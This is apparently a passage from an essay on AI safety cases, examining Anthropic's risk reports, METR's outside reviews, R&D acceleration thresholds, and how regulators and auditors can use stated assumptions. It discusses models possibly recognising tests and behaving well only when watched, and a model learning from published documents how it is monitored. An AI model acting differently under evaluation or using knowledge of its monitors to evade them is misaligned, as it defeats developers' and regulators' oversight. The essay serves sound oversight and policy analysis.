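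Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models, acting on their own, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. They wrote the report as practice for obligations that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. According to METR (2025), which reviewed it, the conclusion applied to two named models and to future models within a specified scope. A guarantee needs this kind of limit, because without one a company could keep citing an old report for a much stronger model.

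Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long, and its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims. One is that the company's description of the possible threats is sufficient. AECL's analysts made the same assumption about the Therac-25 but never argued for it. The report's section on limitations lists four doubts, including that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

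That doubt matters for the third claim, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour, unknown to Anthropic, is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this claim with four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the training of the current models, and its tests of those models. Each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate pieces of evidence can justify a strong conclusion if their errors are independent. But if models behave well because they recognize tests, the tests of earlier and current models could be wrong for the same reason. Littlewood and Rushby had to add this kind of common fault to their formula for reactors.

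METR's reviews of the reports over the year were mixed. METR (2026) found the reasoning in a February report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 weak in places, and thought the results might have been weakened because the model recognized tests. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a separate argument that the same model or a weaker one was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and did not think the report adequately supported it.

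Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August report's misalignment section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which came out on 20 October. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

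The three reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto it or remove parts. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. They did not test the models themselves, so their agreement shows only that three informed readers found the report's conclusion plausible. Their criticism needs less access to be convincing, because a reader can see from the report alone when it fails to support its conclusion.

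People were also more confident in the Nimrod than its safety case justified, because of the aircraft's record. METR's confidence comes from what the models cannot yet do. That may be a better reason, since evaluators can measure some abilities directly, but it assumes the models lack abilities that Anthropic and its competitors are working to give them.

### Reopening the case

A case that depends on an AI system's limited ability has to specify what increase in ability would reopen it. Anthropic's safety policy contains such a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities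 filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

The gap between July and November is a reason to have someone outside the company judge whether a trigger has been met. Auditors should also watch for changes to the trigger. The August report, for example, lists an updated threshold for automated research among its changes from the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but an auditor can apply both versions and report whether the results differ.

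Reviews may also need to be more frequent. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. If so, about as much progress now happens in six months as happened in a year during that earlier period, and a system reviewed every six months can change as much between reviews as one reviewed annually did then.

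### What a regulator can do with a qualified claim

Regulators usually have to permit something or forbid it, and they already base such decisions on lists of conditions. An aviation authority certifies an airplane together with its operating limits and maintenance schedule, and an airline that ignores them may not fly it. A regulator of AI tests could likewise allow them only while every assumption on the list has passed its latest check, and could send an inspector to repeat a check. If the guarantee were only that a model has no internet access, the inspector would first have to work out what to check.

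In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, says that companies' claims about losing control of AI are far too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She also thinks no company's public claims adequately cover all the important questions. She does not think stricter auditing can solve this yet, because nobody has settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. She would rather have investigators produce much more evidence, as scientists do, than check claims in a structured safety case.

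This limits what a well-formed guarantee can achieve. Engineers know how to test whether a machine can reach the internet, but not whether a model has harmful aims, so a company that claimed its model had none would have to leave the test column blank or enter a weak test. The form would still be useful to a regulator, who could see the blank and refuse to rely on that claim. The research Cotra wants would help to develop the missing test.

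Qualifications can also hide a problem. A regulator who receives 200 assumptions may not notice the one that matters. For example, the ministry accepted the Nimrod's safety case even though it left many hazards open. A regulator could reasonably ask for the untested assumptions first, and reject a case whose list of assumptions is too long to check.

### Whether publishing assumptions helps attackers

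An attacker can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look, and sometimes this does real harm. Nobody should publish a flaw before its owner has had time to fix it. A danger specific to AI is that a model may learn from published documents how its developers monitor it.

Most of the useful information is less sensitive than that. A company can disclose that its isolation depends on a package service without naming the software or its version, and a capable attacker would guess that dependence anyway. OpenAI's models found the flaws in the package service without any published list. Publication also lets people who want to help look for flaws. Inoue and Minematsu found the mistake in OCB2 because they could read its proof, and outside researchers broke HAWK before anyone had to depend on it.

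A company can therefore publish the property, the assumptions and the test results, and show the details to outside reviewers in private. This works only if the reviewers can report what the public is missing. For the November assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competing AI developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removal, and published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

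Cotra argues that readers should have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their judgement on difficult scientific questions. METR's table shows readers which of METR's conclusions they would have to take on trust, but it does not meet Cotra's standard, because outsiders cannot assess the missing evidence.
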